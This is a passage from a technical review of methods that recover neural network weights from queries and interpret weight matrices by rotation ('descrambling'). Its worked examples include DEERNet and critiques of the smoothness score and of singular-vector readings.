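With more neurons than inputs, the rows cannot be linearly independent, but the matrices w_i w_i^T still can be. Fornasier, Klock and colleagues (2022), in *Finite Sample Identification of Wide Shallow Neural Networks with Biases*, use the independence of these matrices to recover up to about d² neurons, ignoring a constant and logarithmic factors. They search directly for unit vectors u that maximise the size of u u^T after its projection onto the estimated span. If the span is exact, this size is one when u u^T lies inside it and smaller otherwise.

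Once they have the rows up to sign, they measure second and third derivatives of f along each one to find the signs and estimate the biases. Gradient descent then refines the biases. If ε is the accuracy of the estimated derivatives, no row is off by more than a constant times

(m/α)^1/4 ε^1/2

where α measures how much the Hessians vary across inputs. The theorem covers random rows, output weights that all equal one, a known smooth activation function and outputs without noise. The biases must also be small, roughly between -0.6 and 0.6 for tanh. Above about d neurons, it doesn't guarantee a polynomial running time, because the search may stop at a local maximum that isn't a row.

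In experiments on networks with 50 inputs and 1,000 tanh neurons, the method recovered all the weights and biases, and finding the weights took at most 112 seconds. Stochastic gradient descent failed on a network of this size after 50 minutes with several learning rates.

The span of the Hessians can identify the rows only up to a limit of about d²/2 neurons. Symmetric d × d matrices have only d(d + 1)/2 independent entries, so with enough neurons the span contains every symmetric matrix, including u u^T for every u. For two inputs, this happens at three neurons. If we add a third row to the tanh version of the two-neuron network, not parallel to either of the others, the span gives no information about the rows. In a ReLU network, the same three rows would still produce three separate jumps.

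### Smooth networks with more layers

In a deeper smooth network, the Hessian also contains rank-one terms from later layers. *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Two Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Fornasier, Klock and Rauchensteiner, 2019) calls the vectors in these terms entangled weights. Each is a weighted sum of the rows of W1, with coefficients that depend on the second layer's weights and on the slopes of the first layer's activation functions. The ReLU equivalent is the direction w1 + w2, which was perpendicular to part of the bent boundary.

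Entangled weights change with the input, so the Hessians no longer lie in one fixed span. *Stable Recovery of Entangled Weights* (Fiedler, Fornasier and colleagues, 2021) samples Hessians close to a single point, where the changes are small, and then searches for rank-one matrices as before. The search finds both first-layer rows and entangled weights. The method separates the two by comparing each vector with Hessians from distant inputs, since only the first-layer rows stay the same everywhere. Rolnick and Körding's test for straight boundaries relies on the same fact.

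The sorting step is a heuristic that can distinguish only the first layer, the last layer and everything in between, so it can separate all the layers only when there are at most three. To rebuild the whole network, Fiedler and colleagues also need layers that never get wider from input to output. Their method fails for ReLU networks, whose Hessian is zero almost everywhere.

### Where recovery breaks down

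Nearly parallel rows are much less of a problem for someone who can choose the inputs. In Bakshi and colleagues' example, two neurons have rows (1, a) and (1, -a) and output weights of 1/2, and learning from random inputs takes a very large number of samples when a is small. On the line x_2 = 1, the two crossings are at x_1 = -a and x_1 = a, and a binary search can separate them in about log(1/a) steps. If the search stops too early, it records the sum of the two jumps, (1, 0), and reports one neuron that doesn't exist. More generally, Milli and colleagues prove that if two rows of length one satisfy |w_i · w_j| ≤ 1 - c, the probability that their crossings on a random line are less than ε apart is at most 3^4/3 (ε/c)^2/3. The search therefore needs finer steps as c shrinks, which takes few extra queries but requires more numerical precision.

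Noise is more damaging. A second derivative estimated with steps of 0.001 divides differences between outputs by 0.001², so errors of one millionth in the outputs become errors of about one in the Hessian, while the second derivative of tanh never exceeds 0.77. Larger steps reduce this problem but make the finite-difference approximation less accurate. Rolnick and Körding acknowledge that adding noise to a network's outputs defeats their method. Fornasier and colleagues give a version for inputs drawn at random from a known distribution, which can tolerate noise because it uses weighted averages of the outputs instead of differences.

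A neuron that never switches between active and inactive produces no jump in the gradient. With a bias of 10, for example, the first neuron of the two-neuron network would be active on practically every standard Gaussian input and would look like part of a linear function. Long search lines can still reach its boundary, but only at inputs far from the data. Similarly, a tanh neuron contributes almost nothing to the Hessian if its preactivations stay close to zero, where tanh is almost straight.

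It is hard to judge from these experiments how often such problems occur in trained networks. The three papers by Fornasier and colleagues and the one by Fiedler and colleagues establish their results mainly on planted networks, whose weights the researchers drew at random and then tried to recover. Random rows in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, which is the easiest case, but training can produce near-duplicate rows, as well as neurons that hardly affect the output.

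In their experiments on trained networks, Milli and colleagues fitted a second network to the first one's outputs and gradients instead of searching for jumps. For a small convolutional classifier of handwritten digits, the second network reached 95% accuracy with 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 queries without them. Averaging each gradient over noisy copies of the input, which blurs the jumps, made practically no difference. They measured success only by accuracy, so the second network's rows may have been quite different from the first's.

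The best evidence from trained networks comes from Rolnick and Körding, who compared the weights their method recovered with the true ones. The method recovered the first layer accurately in networks trained on handwritten digits and in networks trained to memorise 1,000 random points. The networks were small, with only 10 neurons in each later hidden layer, and their outputs were free of noise.

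## Descrambling by smoothness and the DEERNet case

Someone who knows every entry of W1 may still be unable to tell what the layer does. Amey and colleagues had this problem with a small network they had trained to analyse laboratory measurements, so they looked for a rotation P that would make P W1 readable. They assume that, for each layer, some transformation puts the signals into a form from which a competent human can tell what the network has computed so far. The method doesn't test this assumption, because minimising a readability score always returns some rotation, whether or not the result means anything.

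### Why a rotation

Amey and colleagues require the transformation to be linear, so that it treats a sum of signals consistently with the separate signals, and invertible, so that it loses no information. The possible transformations should include every reordering of the neurons, because their original order is arbitrary. They should also form a continuous family, because searching through separate reorderings is hard when even 32 neurons have about 2.6 × 10^35 of them.

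They settle on rotations without reflections, the group SO(m). This group contains only half of the reorderings, since swapping two neurons is a reflection, but it does contain every swap combined with a sign flip. One of their arguments for rotations is that physical signals are often defined only up to a rotation. For instance, a cosine transform rewrites a signal as a list of wave strengths and loses nothing. This explains why a rotation can be harmless, but not why a rotation should be enough to recover the readable form. If recovering it required stretching some hidden directions, the method would not find it.

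### Measuring smoothness

The readability score is up to the user. Amey and colleagues mention periodicity, locality and entropy as options, but chose smoothness because their network processes signals that vary smoothly in time. For a list v of m values, the score is ‖D v‖², where D is a matrix that approximates the second derivative. A simple version is

(D v)_i = v_(i-1) - 2 v_i + v_(i+1)

with the first and last values treated as neighbours. The list (1, -1, 1, -1) then scores 64, while the same values in the order (1, 1, -1, -1) score 16. Amey and colleagues use a more accurate D, which splits v into waves and multiplies each by minus its squared frequency. Doubling a wave's frequency multiplies its score by 16.

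Rotations can do much more than reorder values. The list (1, 1, 1, 1) has the same length as the other two and scores zero, so some rotation makes either of them perfectly smooth. The same is true of any single signal. The score is informative only because one rotation has to serve all the training inputs, the columns of X, at once:

minimise ‖D P W1 X‖² over rotations P

Without a restriction on P, the best choice would be P = 0, which makes every signal smooth by erasing it. Amey and colleagues give this as the reason for keeping P invertible. But P = I/10 is also invertible, and it cuts the score by a factor of 100. *An Application of Artificial Intelligence to a Linear Inverse Problem* (Keeley, 2024), a doctoral thesis by one of Amey's co-authors, gives a better reason for requiring P to be a rotation, which is that this rules out any gain from shrinking the signals.

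#### Signals and weights

Minimising ‖D P W1‖² instead would smooth the columns of the descrambled weights. Amey and colleagues stress that their score is less strict, because a matrix can produce smooth signals without being smooth itself. For example, if one input is always zero, its column of P W1 can be arbitrarily jagged without affecting any signal. The score gives heavy weight to input patterns that vary a lot in the training data and almost none to rare ones.

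The difference disappears for white inputs. In that case X X^T = n I, where n is the number of inputs, and

‖D P W1 X‖² = n ‖D P W1‖²

so both scores select the same rotations. The inputs in Amey and colleagues' application are smooth time traces, in which neighbouring values are strongly correlated, so there the choice matters. It also means that the descrambled weights depend on the training data as well as on W1.

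### Searching with the Cayley transform

The search has to change P gradually and keep it a rotation throughout. Amey and colleagues use the Cayley transform,

P = (I - Q)(I + Q)^-1

where Q is antisymmetric, meaning that Q^T = -Q. The result is always a rotation, because I + Q and I - Q commute and so

P^T P = (I - Q)^-1 (I + Q)(I - Q)(I + Q)^-1 = I

The entries of Q above the diagonal can take any values, and they determine the rest. This turns a constrained problem into an unconstrained minimisation over m(m - 1)/2 numbers, which is 32,640 for 256 hidden units.

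With two hidden units, Q = [0, q; -q, 0] gives a rotation by an angle of 2 arctan q. Setting q = 0.5 produces

P = [0.6, -0.8; 0.8, 0.6]

which is the rotation that turns the two-neuron network's W1 into the identity matrix. A half-turn would need an infinite q, but the search can get as close to it as necessary. The matrix exponential of Q would also give a rotation, but Amey and colleagues rejected it because its derivatives are expensive and it causes numerical problems.

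They derived a formula for the gradient of the score with respect to Q and passed it to L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates curvature from earlier gradients. The formula depends on the training data only through the m × m matrix S S^T, where S = W1 X. A program can build up this matrix in batches, so any hardware that can train the network can also descramble it. The search starts from P = I, and because several rotations achieve the best score, the starting point can affect the answer. Sule and colleagues later showed that an eigendecomposition can replace the search.

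### The problem DEERNet solves

Double electron-electron resonance (DEER) measures distances of a few nanometres within molecules such as proteins. Researchers attach two magnetic tags to the molecule, freeze the sample and record a signal that oscillates as the tags interact. Its frequency is proportional to 1/r³, where r is the distance between the tags.

A flexible molecule has many possible distances, and the ideal signal is a weighted sum over all of them:

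Γ(t) = ∫ p(r) γ(r, t) dr

Here γ(r, t) is the known signal for a single distance, and p(r) is the distribution researchers want to find. Calculating Γ from p is easy, but the reverse problem is ill-posed because tiny changes in the signal can produce large changes in the recovered p. Real recordings also contain noise and a slowly decaying background from tags on other molecules. Researchers usually fit and remove the background, then choose a p(r) that fits the remaining signal and has a small second derivative. Amey and colleagues later used this same measure of smoothness for readability.

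Worswick, Spencer and colleagues (2018), in *Deep neural network processing of DEER data*, trained networks to convert DEER recordings directly into distance distributions. True distributions are rarely known, so they generated random ones and simulated the recordings. The networks, called DEERNet, also worked on real measurements. Networks trained on signals with at most three distances recovered all four from a signal with four, which suggests that they had learned to invert the integral in general.

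Amey and colleagues mainly analysed the simplest version:

p = logsig(W2 tanh(W1 x))

The input x is a recording with 256 time points, the output p gives probabilities for 256 distances, and logsig(z) = 1/(1 + e^-z) keeps the output positive. Training used 100,000 simulated traces. Dropping small singular values from the weight matrices can shrink the hidden layer from 256 units to 80. In earlier tests, however, Worswick and colleagues found that narrowing a layer and retraining made networks somewhat less accurate, even though the extra neurons had looked unnecessary based on the singular values. Two-layer networks were also the least accurate of their fully connected networks of constant width, with a mean relative error of 0.090, compared with 0.069 for five layers.

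### Reading the first layer

The raw W1 looks like noise. After descrambling, it shows a pattern of interlocking waves, which suggested to Amey and colleagues that the layer was changing the frequencies of its input. To check, they applied the Fourier transform F, which converts a signal into a list of frequencies, to both sides of the matrix:

F P W1 F^-1

Each entry of this matrix gives the amount of one input frequency that the layer converts into one output frequency. They identified three operations in a picture of the entries' absolute values:

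- A low-pass filter removes high frequencies, which contain much of the noise.
- A notch filter removes a narrow band around zero frequency, where the slowly decaying background lies.
- Between these limits, the large entries follow a cubic curve, so that the output frequency is roughly the cube root of the input frequency.

The cube root makes physical sense because the input frequency is proportional to 1/r³. Its cube root is proportional to 1/r, so doubling the distance r halves the output frequency instead of dividing it by eight.

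Some of these readings depend on descrambling more than others. Rotations preserve lengths, so ‖P W1 x‖ = ‖W1 x‖ for every input x, including a pure wave. The scrambled weights or the Gram matrix are therefore enough to work out which input frequencies the layer suppresses. The cube-root reading, however, requires an output frequency, which is undefined until P gives the hidden units an order, so it depends on the smoothness score as well as on the network.

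### The second layer and deeper networks

For the second layer, Amey and colleagues minimised the roughness of W2 along its hidden dimension as well as that of the hidden activations. The descrambled matrix converts fast oscillations into short distances and slow ones into long distances. The input patterns in its SVD are slightly distorted sine waves. The output patterns resemble Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family of increasingly wavy curves, but rotating the hidden layer cannot change these output patterns.

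The network uses only the less wavy polynomials, fewer than a grid of 256 points could represent. According to Amey and colleagues, this keeps the output smooth and explains how the network handles an ill-posed problem. They could not explain why training produced Chebyshev polynomials in particular.

A three-layer version has similar first and last layers, but its middle layer reverses the phases of some frequencies. Amey and colleagues suggested that this allows training to reach transformations that include a reflection, which gradual changes to a rotation cannot produce. To test this, they checked that the middle matrix had a negative determinant, as a reflection does. This is weak evidence, because swapping two neurons in the first hidden layer, along with their connections, reverses the sign of that determinant without changing the network's function.

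Keeley, who had descrambled the middle layer for the original study, later examined networks with three to five layers and interpreted their middle layers differently. Keeley's thesis describes these layers as probably removing noise and finds no clear purpose for the phase changes, which later layers often reverse.

### A replica built from standard filters

To check their interpretation, Amey and colleagues built a replacement for the two-layer network from standard signal-processing tools. It has three parts:

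1. A low-pass filter removes noise.
2. A notch filter at zero frequency removes the background.
3. A matrix T converts the cleaned signal into a distance distribution.

They chose the filters' frequency bands to match the descrambled first layer approximately. The matrix T combines the cube-root step with the second layer's conversion to distances. To find it, they took many known distributions, as the columns of a matrix Y, and the matching ideal signals, as the columns of K, and minimised

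‖T K - Y‖² + λ ‖T‖²

which gives T = Y K^T (K K^T + λI)^-1. The penalty λ keeps T from overreacting to small changes in the signal.

On a simulated recording with a known answer, the filtered signal matched the correct one apart from some remaining noise, and the final distances agreed reasonably well. Across a large set of inputs, the replica performed similarly to the network, but Amey and colleagues occasionally had to adjust the filter bands by hand. They say these adjustments always had a physical explanation. The trained network uses the same weights for every input, so the adjustments gave the replica an advantage. The need for them also suggests that fixed filters leave out something the network does.

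The replica shows that the proposed steps can solve the problem, but not that the network uses them. T comes from the physics of DEER, not from the network's weights, and has no separate cube-root step, so the replica would work just as well if the cube-root reading were wrong. DEER researchers working without neural networks also already did something similar, removing noise and background before a regularised inversion. A more direct test would compare the replica's intermediate signals with P W1 x on the same inputs, or change the network's weights to disable one proposed filter and see whether the predicted error appears.

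### One hundred networks

DEERNet estimates its uncertainty by comparing the outputs of 100 networks, each trained from a different random start. Amey and colleagues report that descrambling gave the same interpretation for all of them, apart from circular shifts of the hidden units, overall signs and the phases of frequency components. They add that larger networks might learn different strategies, though the researchers had not yet seen this.

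Different descrambled matrices can have the same smoothness score. D treats the hidden units as a ring, so moving every value one place around the ring leaves ‖D P W1 X‖² unchanged. Reversing all the signs or shifting the phase of one frequency also leaves it unchanged, because the score depends only on the strength of each frequency. With 80 hidden units, 39 phases can change independently, so descrambling the same network twice could produce two different-looking matrices. The Fourier picture of the first layer would be the same for both, because it shows only absolute values.

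The agreement is good evidence that the interpretation does not depend on one lucky training run, but it says little about individual neurons. Suppose the first layers of two networks differ only by a rotation, W1' = R W1. If P is a best rotation for W1, then P R^T is a best rotation for W1', and

(P R^T)(R W1) = P W1

Both networks then have the same descrambled weights, however different their neurons are. All 100 networks also learned the same physics, and Amey and colleagues descrambled them with the same score. They describe the agreement in words but don't quantify it.

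### When smoothness is the wrong score

If a layer's input is a list of frequencies, there is no reason to expect smooth hidden signals. For such layers, Amey and colleagues propose making the hidden signals as similar as possible to the inputs by choosing P to maximise either the sum of the diagonal entries of P W1 or the sum of their squares.

When W1 is square, the first version has a simple solution. With W1 = U S V^T, the diagonal sum of P W1 equals that of (V^T P U) S. Since V^T P U is a rotation, none of its diagonal entries can exceed one, and the sum is greatest when they all equal one. This gives P = V U^T, if we allow reflections, and

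P W1 = V S V^T = (W1^T W1)^1/2

So the descrambled matrix is the square root of the Gram matrix, and it depends on the training data only through W1. For the two-neuron network it is the identity, although neither neuron's weights lie along an input axis.

Amey and colleagues tried the sum of squares on a network that removes noise from speech recordings. Its input contains 129 frequencies at each of eight moments, or 1,032 numbers. The best rotation brought only about half of the matrix's norm onto the main diagonal, where the entries formed a gentle low-pass filter. Most of the rest lay on other diagonals, each linking a frequency at one moment to the same frequency at another. The researchers interpreted these diagonals as averaging or cancelling frequencies across time and left the details to specialists.

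A strong main diagonal would be weak evidence of structure by itself, because the procedure maximises it. For a large square matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers, a rotation can put at least 72% of the squared norm on the main diagonal. The other diagonals are better evidence, since the score doesn't include them. Before choosing any rotation, Amey and colleagues had seen a sign of this structure in the rows of the raw matrix, which had a faint pattern that repeated every 129 entries.

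### The need for expertise

Amey and colleagues call the amount of specialist knowledge they needed "discomfiting". They accept that the descrambled first layer of DEERNet may still be uninterpretable to a non-specialist, but point out that the original matrix was uninterpretable to everyone. They advise first using other methods to establish what each layer does, then using descrambling to find out how the layer does it.

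Keeley goes further and calls the interpretations subjective, because they rely on prior knowledge of the problem. Someone who knows that DEER frequencies depend on the cube of the distance is more likely to see a cubic curve in a noisy picture, whether or not one is there.

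## What smoothness descrambling computes

Amey and colleagues searched for the smoothest rotation numerically, but a short formula gives the same answer. Sule, Spencer and Czaja (2023), in *Emergence of the SVD as an Interpretable Factorization in Deep Learning*, an earlier version of their paper on the limits of descrambling, showed that the best rotation is

P = T U^T

where T comes from the smoothness score alone and U from the preactivations. With this formula, a reader can trace each feature of a descrambled picture to the network, the training data or the score.

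### Deriving the formula

Suppose the inputs have mean zero and covariance Σ. The preactivations then have covariance C = W1 Σ W1^T, and for n training inputs the score is

‖D P W1 X‖² = n tr(D^T D P C P^T)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the mean is not zero, the same formula holds with the average of x x^T in place of Σ.

Both C and D^T D are symmetric, so each has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. The columns of U are the eigenvectors of C, which are the principal directions of the preactivations, in order of decreasing variance c_1 ≥ c_2 ≥ ... ≥ c_m. The columns of T are the eigenvectors of D^T D, in order of increasing roughness μ_1 ≤ μ_2 ≤ ... ≤ μ_m. The proof then has four steps:

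1. Let Q = T^T P U. This is a rotation whenever P is, so choosing Q amounts to choosing P.
2. In terms of Q, the trace is the sum of μ_i c_j Q_ij² over all i and j. The number Q_ij² is the share of the variance c_j that P assigns to the roughness μ_i.
3. In any rotation, the squares in each row and each column sum to one. By a theorem of Birkhoff, a table of shares with this property is a weighted average of one-to-one pairings, so no way of splitting the variances can beat the best pairing.
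4. The best pairing matches the largest variance with the smallest roughness, the second largest with the second smallest, and so on. This is the rearrangement inequality. For two directions, the wrong pairing costs more by (μ_2 - μ_1)(c_1 - c_2), which is never negative.

The best pairing is Q = I, which gives P = T U^T. This P maps the hidden direction in which the preactivations vary most to the smoothest pattern, the next direction to the next smoothest, and so on. The formula also works in later layers if C is the average of h h^T, where h is the vector of signals at that layer.

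Researchers in optimisation call a trace of this form the Brockett cost function. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2021) prove a more general version of the pairing rule in *On Generalizing Trace Minimization* and describe all the solutions. They note that an eigenvalue of zero can go with any leftover partner without changing the trace. If the preactivations never vary in some hidden direction, P can therefore send that direction to any unused pattern.

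The formula also shows that a numerical search is unlikely to settle on a wrong answer. When the eigenvalues are distinct and positive, *Steepest descent algorithm on orthogonal Stiefel manifolds* (2017) shows that the stationary points of the Brockett function are exactly the matrices of eigenvectors, so every pairing is a place where the gradient vanishes. But if two directions i and j have the wrong order, rotating them into each other by an angle θ lowers the trace by

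|μ_i - μ_j| |c_i - c_j| sin²θ

so a wrong pairing is never a local minimum. The slope can still be very shallow when two variances are close, as in Bao and colleagues' autoencoders. Excluding reflections, as Amey and colleagues do, makes no difference to the best score, because reversing the sign of one column of T turns a reflection into a proper rotation.

### Large samples and close eigenvalues

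Sule and colleagues' main theorem assumes white inputs, so the average of x x^T approaches the identity as the number of samples grows. C then approaches W1 W1^T, and U approaches the left singular vectors of W1. They prove that P converges to T U^T with probability one if the nonzero singular values of W1 are all different.

Without this condition, the principal directions are not well defined. Consider two hidden directions with variances c_1 and c_2, and suppose that sampling error adds a spurious covariance e between them. Ignoring errors in the variances themselves, the estimated directions are off by an angle θ with

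tan 2θ = 2e/(c_1 - c_2)

With 10,000 Gaussian samples and variances of 1.01 and 1.00, e is typically about 0.01, and the directions are off by about 32 degrees. With variances of 4 and 1, they are off by about 0.4 degrees. As Sule and colleagues note, a tiny change to any matrix is enough to make its singular values distinct, but nearly equal singular values also cause trouble in practice.

In the extreme case of the two-neuron network, W1 is a rotation, so for white inputs C = I and every P has the same score. A search therefore stops immediately and returns the rotation it started from. If it starts from P = I, it returns the true neurons only because of that starting point.

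### White inputs

When the inputs are white, U is also the left factor in the SVD W1 = U S V^T. The descrambled weights are therefore

P W1 = T U^T U S V^T = T S V^T

This is the SVD of W1 with U replaced by a fixed set of patterns. It can also happen with inputs other than noise. Sule and colleagues give the example of pure oscillations whose frequency is uniformly random over a whole number of periods. Their covariance is also the identity.

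The result can be harder to read than the original. Take a layer with

W1 = [2, 0; 0, 1]

in which each neuron reads a single input. With only two hidden units on a ring, each unit has the other as its neighbour on both sides, so the second difference is

D = [-2, 2; 2, -2]

Rotating the hidden layer by an angle θ gives a score of 40 - 24 sin 2θ per input. The score is 40 for the original layer and reaches its minimum of 16 at 45 degrees, where

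P W1 = [1.41, -0.71; 1.41, 0.71]

Descrambling cuts the roughness by 60%, but it also replaces two neurons that each depend on one input with two that mix both inputs. The first column is now constant and the second alternates in sign, because those are the two eigenvectors of D^T D. Descrambling with Amey and colleagues' alternative score, the sum of the diagonal entries, would have left this layer unchanged.

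### Signals with noise

Real training data contain a signal as well as noise. If x = s + σξ, where ξ is white noise independent of the signal s, then

C = W1 Σ_s W1^T + σ² W1 W1^T

where Σ_s is the covariance of the signal. As σ grows, the second term dominates, and the principal directions approach the left singular vectors of W1. Sule and colleagues prove that the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to 1/σ².

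Suppose the signal in the two-input layer above is always a multiple of (1, 1), with a variance of one in each input. The table shows how far the first principal direction lies from the first neuron.

| Noise level σ | Angle from the first neuron |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26.6° |
| 1 | 16.8° |
| 3 | 3.8° |
| 10 | 0.4° |

Every row has the same weights, but the descrambled weights differ. Two people who correctly descramble the same network, one using cleaner recordings and the other using noisier versions of them, will therefore get different matrices.

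### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of its input. If the input wraps around at the ends and the filter is symmetric, the singular vectors of W1 are waves, like the columns of T. Sule and colleagues conclude that, for white inputs, descrambling leaves such a layer unchanged. This is true only if the filter amplifies smooth waves more than rough ones. Compare

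[2, 1; 1, 2] and [2, -1; -1, 2]

in which each neuron adds or subtracts half as much of its neighbour's input. The first matrix amplifies the constant pattern by 3 and the alternating pattern by 1, so it already has the best possible score, 16. The second matrix does the reverse and scores 144. Descrambling can bring this down to 16 with

P = [1, 0; 0, -1] and P W1 = [2, -1; 1, -2]

P exchanges frequencies by turning the alternating pattern into the constant one and vice versa. It does not reorder the two neurons, and swapping them would leave the score at 144. Descrambling obscures the structure of the original matrix, which is clearly one filter at two positions.

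### What remains after linear training

For a two-layer linear network trained on white inputs, Sule and colleagues use a known description of gradient descent in which W1 has the form

W1 = R A V^T

at every moment of training. Here V holds the input patterns from the SVD of the covariance between outputs and inputs, A is a diagonal matrix of strengths that grow during training, and R is a rotation that depends on the random starting weights. Descrambling replaces R with T and gives T A V^T. Everything in this matrix comes from the statistics of the training data or from the smoothness score, apart from the progress of training recorded in A.

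This helps explain why a network trained on an inverse problem like DEER might have physically meaningful input patterns. Suppose a linear network learns to recover a white unknown p from the recording x = K p + σξ, where K is a known measurement matrix. The covariance between p and x is K^T, so V consists of the signal patterns that the measurement produces.

When the inputs are not white, the patterns are ordered by their variance in the hidden layer rather than by their strength in W1. A pattern's variance in the hidden layer is its squared strength in W1 multiplied by its variance in the data. Let s_i be the singular values of K. In a minimum weight-norm solution, pattern i has squared strength s_i/(s_i² + σ²) in W1 and variance s_i² + σ² in the data, so its variance in the hidden layer is s_i. The table shows three patterns for σ = 1.

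| Singular value in K | Squared strength in W1 | Variance in the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.2 |

The order depends heavily on the data used to descramble this network. Using the network's own training data pairs the first pattern with the smoothest of the three waves, while using white noise pairs it with the roughest, because the network amplifies strong signals least.

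### Why descrambling cannot identify neurons

Two first layers that differ only by a rotation R have the same descrambled weights, because U becomes R U in the formula and the rotation cancels:

T (R U)^T R W1 = T U^T W1

It follows that the result depends only on the Gram matrix W1^T W1, the data covariance Σ and the smoothness score. Someone who has these but has never seen W1 can compute the descrambled weights directly:

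1. Find the eigenvectors q_i of W1^T W1 Σ that have nonzero eigenvalues c_i, and put them in order of decreasing c_i.
2. Scale each one so that q_i^T Σ q_i = c_i.
3. Use the q_i as the rows of a matrix and multiply it on the left by the matching columns of T.

This works because q_i = W1^T u_i, where u_i is the i-th principal direction of the preactivations. Multiplying C u_i = c_i u_i on the left by W1^T gives W1^T W1 Σ q_i = c_i q_i. If the inputs span the whole input space, the patterns q_i account for all of W1.

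Descrambled weights therefore cannot show which mixtures of the inputs the individual neurons compute. The calculation does not use the activation function φ, which is what singles out the neurons in a relu or tanh network. Replacing φ with a different function while keeping W1 would leave the descrambled first layer unchanged.

Descrambling the activations instead of the preactivations does involve φ, and the cancellation no longer works because φ(R z) usually differs from R φ(z). But this is not enough to find the neurons. For example, with 32 relu neurons that have orthonormal weight rows and standard Gaussian inputs, the average product of two activations is 1/2 for a neuron with itself and 1/(2π) for two different neurons. The matrix of these averages has one eigenvector with equal entries, and the other 31 eigenvalues are all the same. Any rotation that keeps that eigenvector fixed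 therefore achieves the best score, however much it mixes the neurons.

### Where the waves come from

Amey and colleagues' D treats the hidden units as a ring, and the eigenvectors of D^T D are waves around that ring. The smoothest is constant. Next come a sine and a cosine with one cycle, then a pair with two cycles, and so on. Writing t_i for the i-th column of T, the descrambled weights are

P W1 = t_1 q_1^T + t_2 q_2^T + ... + t_m q_m^T

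so each input pattern q_i appears in the picture multiplied by a single wave along the hidden dimension. This happens for any W1, including one filled with random numbers. When Sule and colleagues descrambled a trained network using Gaussian noise as the input, the left singular vectors of the result were perfect waves, as the formula requires.

The interlocking waves in DEERNet's first layer therefore have two sources. The oscillations along the time axis come from the patterns q_i, which depend on the network and its data. The oscillations along the hidden dimension come from the matrix D. Amey and colleagues took the combination as a sign that the layer converts frequencies, but the oscillations along the hidden dimension would be there whatever the layer did. Descrambling an untrained network would be a simple control.

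The formula also changes the meaning of the Fourier picture. A wave with k cycles corresponds to the patterns ranked 2k and 2k + 1 by variance, so the "output frequency" is about half a pattern's rank. A cubic curve therefore means that the patterns' main input frequency rises with the cube of their rank. This relationship may still reflect the physics of DEER, since both the network and its training data do, but it is not evidence that the layer converts an input frequency to its cube root.

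#### Phases that the score leaves free

The smoothness score does not determine the phases that varied between Amey and colleagues' 100 networks, because D^T D has repeated eigenvalues. The sine and cosine with the same number of cycles are equally rough, so rotating such a pair changes its phase but not the score. If the order of the variances had differed between networks, patterns would also have moved to other frequencies. The reported agreement suggests that the main patterns kept their frequencies.

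This freedom also weakens Amey and colleagues' explanation of the phase reversals in the middle layer of the three-layer network. Reversing the sign of the sine at one frequency, but not the cosine, creates or removes such a reversal without changing the smoothness score. The pattern of reversals could therefore come from where the search happened to stop.

In the two-layer network, the slightly distorted sine waves in the SVD of the descrambled W2 have a similar origin. Amey and colleagues thought that imperfect training was the likely cause of the distortion. But if we add the two parts of their score for this layer, the roughness of the activations and that of W2, the formula still applies, with

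C = H H^T + W2^T W2

where the columns of H are the hidden activations. The input patterns of the descrambled W2 are then exact waves if the two terms have the same eigenvectors, and distorted waves if they don't. So the sine waves follow largely from the score, and perfectly trained networks could show the distortion too.

### The dispute over singular vectors

Amey and colleagues warn that a weight matrix's singular vectors are scrambled, so its SVD reveals only the rank unless one descrambles the matrix first. They say this first about W2 and later about weight matrices in general. Whether they are right depends on which sides of the matrix connect to a hidden layer. In the table, R and R' are unknown rotations of the hidden layers.

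| Layer | Scrambled form | Unchanged parts of the SVD |
|---|---|---|
| First | R W | Strengths and input patterns |
| Middle | R' W R^T | Strengths |
| Last | W R^T | Strengths and output patterns |

The claim holds in full for middle layers only, since the raw first and last layers still contain their input and output patterns.

Sule and colleagues take the opposite view and argue that the singular vectors of raw weights can themselves explain a network. Besides DEERNet, they studied four-layer networks that estimate two decay times, T_1 and T_2, from noisy versions of the curve

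y(t) = 0.6 exp(-t/T_1) + 0.4 exp(-t/T_2)

a problem that comes up in magnetic resonance measurements. The strongest right singular vectors of the first layer looked like curves of the same kind, and sums of two exponentials fitted them well once the coefficients could be negative. This happened at several noise levels. One group of networks received each noisy curve together with a smoothed copy, and their singular vectors contained two distinct shapes. Sule and colleagues suggest that this larger set of shapes explains why these networks were more accurate.

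They conclude that the networks store the signal model in V. Gradient descent can explain at least part of the resemblance, because each step adds a weighted sum of training inputs to every row of W1. Apart from what is left of the random starting weights, the right singular vectors must therefore be combinations of the training curves and their noise. Finding decay curves in V shows that the network trained on decay curves, but not how it uses them to estimate T_1 and T_2.

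Sule and colleagues also acknowledge that descrambling and the SVD of W1 are not equivalent for realistic data. The SVD of W1 does not depend on Σ, whereas descrambling gives more weight to patterns that vary a lot in the data. The SVD of W1 Σ^1/2 includes this weighting. Its left singular vectors are exactly the principal directions U, and its squared singular values are the variances c_i. For later layers, whose signals are nonlinear functions of the input, Sule and colleagues apply their theorems to the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives at the average input. This approximation is needed only to connect descrambling with an SVD, because P = T U^T is exact for the recorded signals of any layer.

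Descrambling adds to such an SVD the matrix T, which is the same for every network with the same number of hidden units. Multiplying the descrambled weights by T^T removes the waves and leaves U^T W1, a list of the input patterns q_i in order of variance. This list contains all the information about the network that the descrambled matrix does, and it is easier to read because each pattern has its own row instead of being spread over all the hidden units.

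## How the procedures for choosing a rotation compare

Descrambled weights depend on the network, the data used to descramble it, the score, and sometimes the solver. Comparisons are easiest to interpret when only one of these changes.

### Four solutions for one layer

Sule and colleagues descrambled DEERNet's first layer in four ways, using the same data and smoothness score. Three runs used gradient descent. One started from P = I, one from P = T, and one replaced D^T D with the diagonal matrix of its eigenvalues and multiplied the result by T afterwards. The fourth calculated P = T U^T directly with an eigensolver. The rotations looked quite different, but P W1 looked nearly the same in all four cases.

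In the Fourier transforms of the descrambled weights, most of the norm was at hidden frequencies between -10 and 10. The table gives the share of the norm outside this band.

| Rotation | Share of the norm outside the band |
|---|---|
| None (raw weights) | 0.786 |
| Gradient descent from P = I | 0.0587 |
| Gradient descent from P = T | 0.0540 |
| Gradient descent with the diagonal matrix | 0.0763 |
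| Eigensolver | 0.00966 |

Sule and colleagues say the descrambled weights have less than 5% of their norm outside the band, but by these numbers this is true only of the eigensolver's solution. They suggest the eigensolver may be better for explaining networks because its cutoff is sharper.

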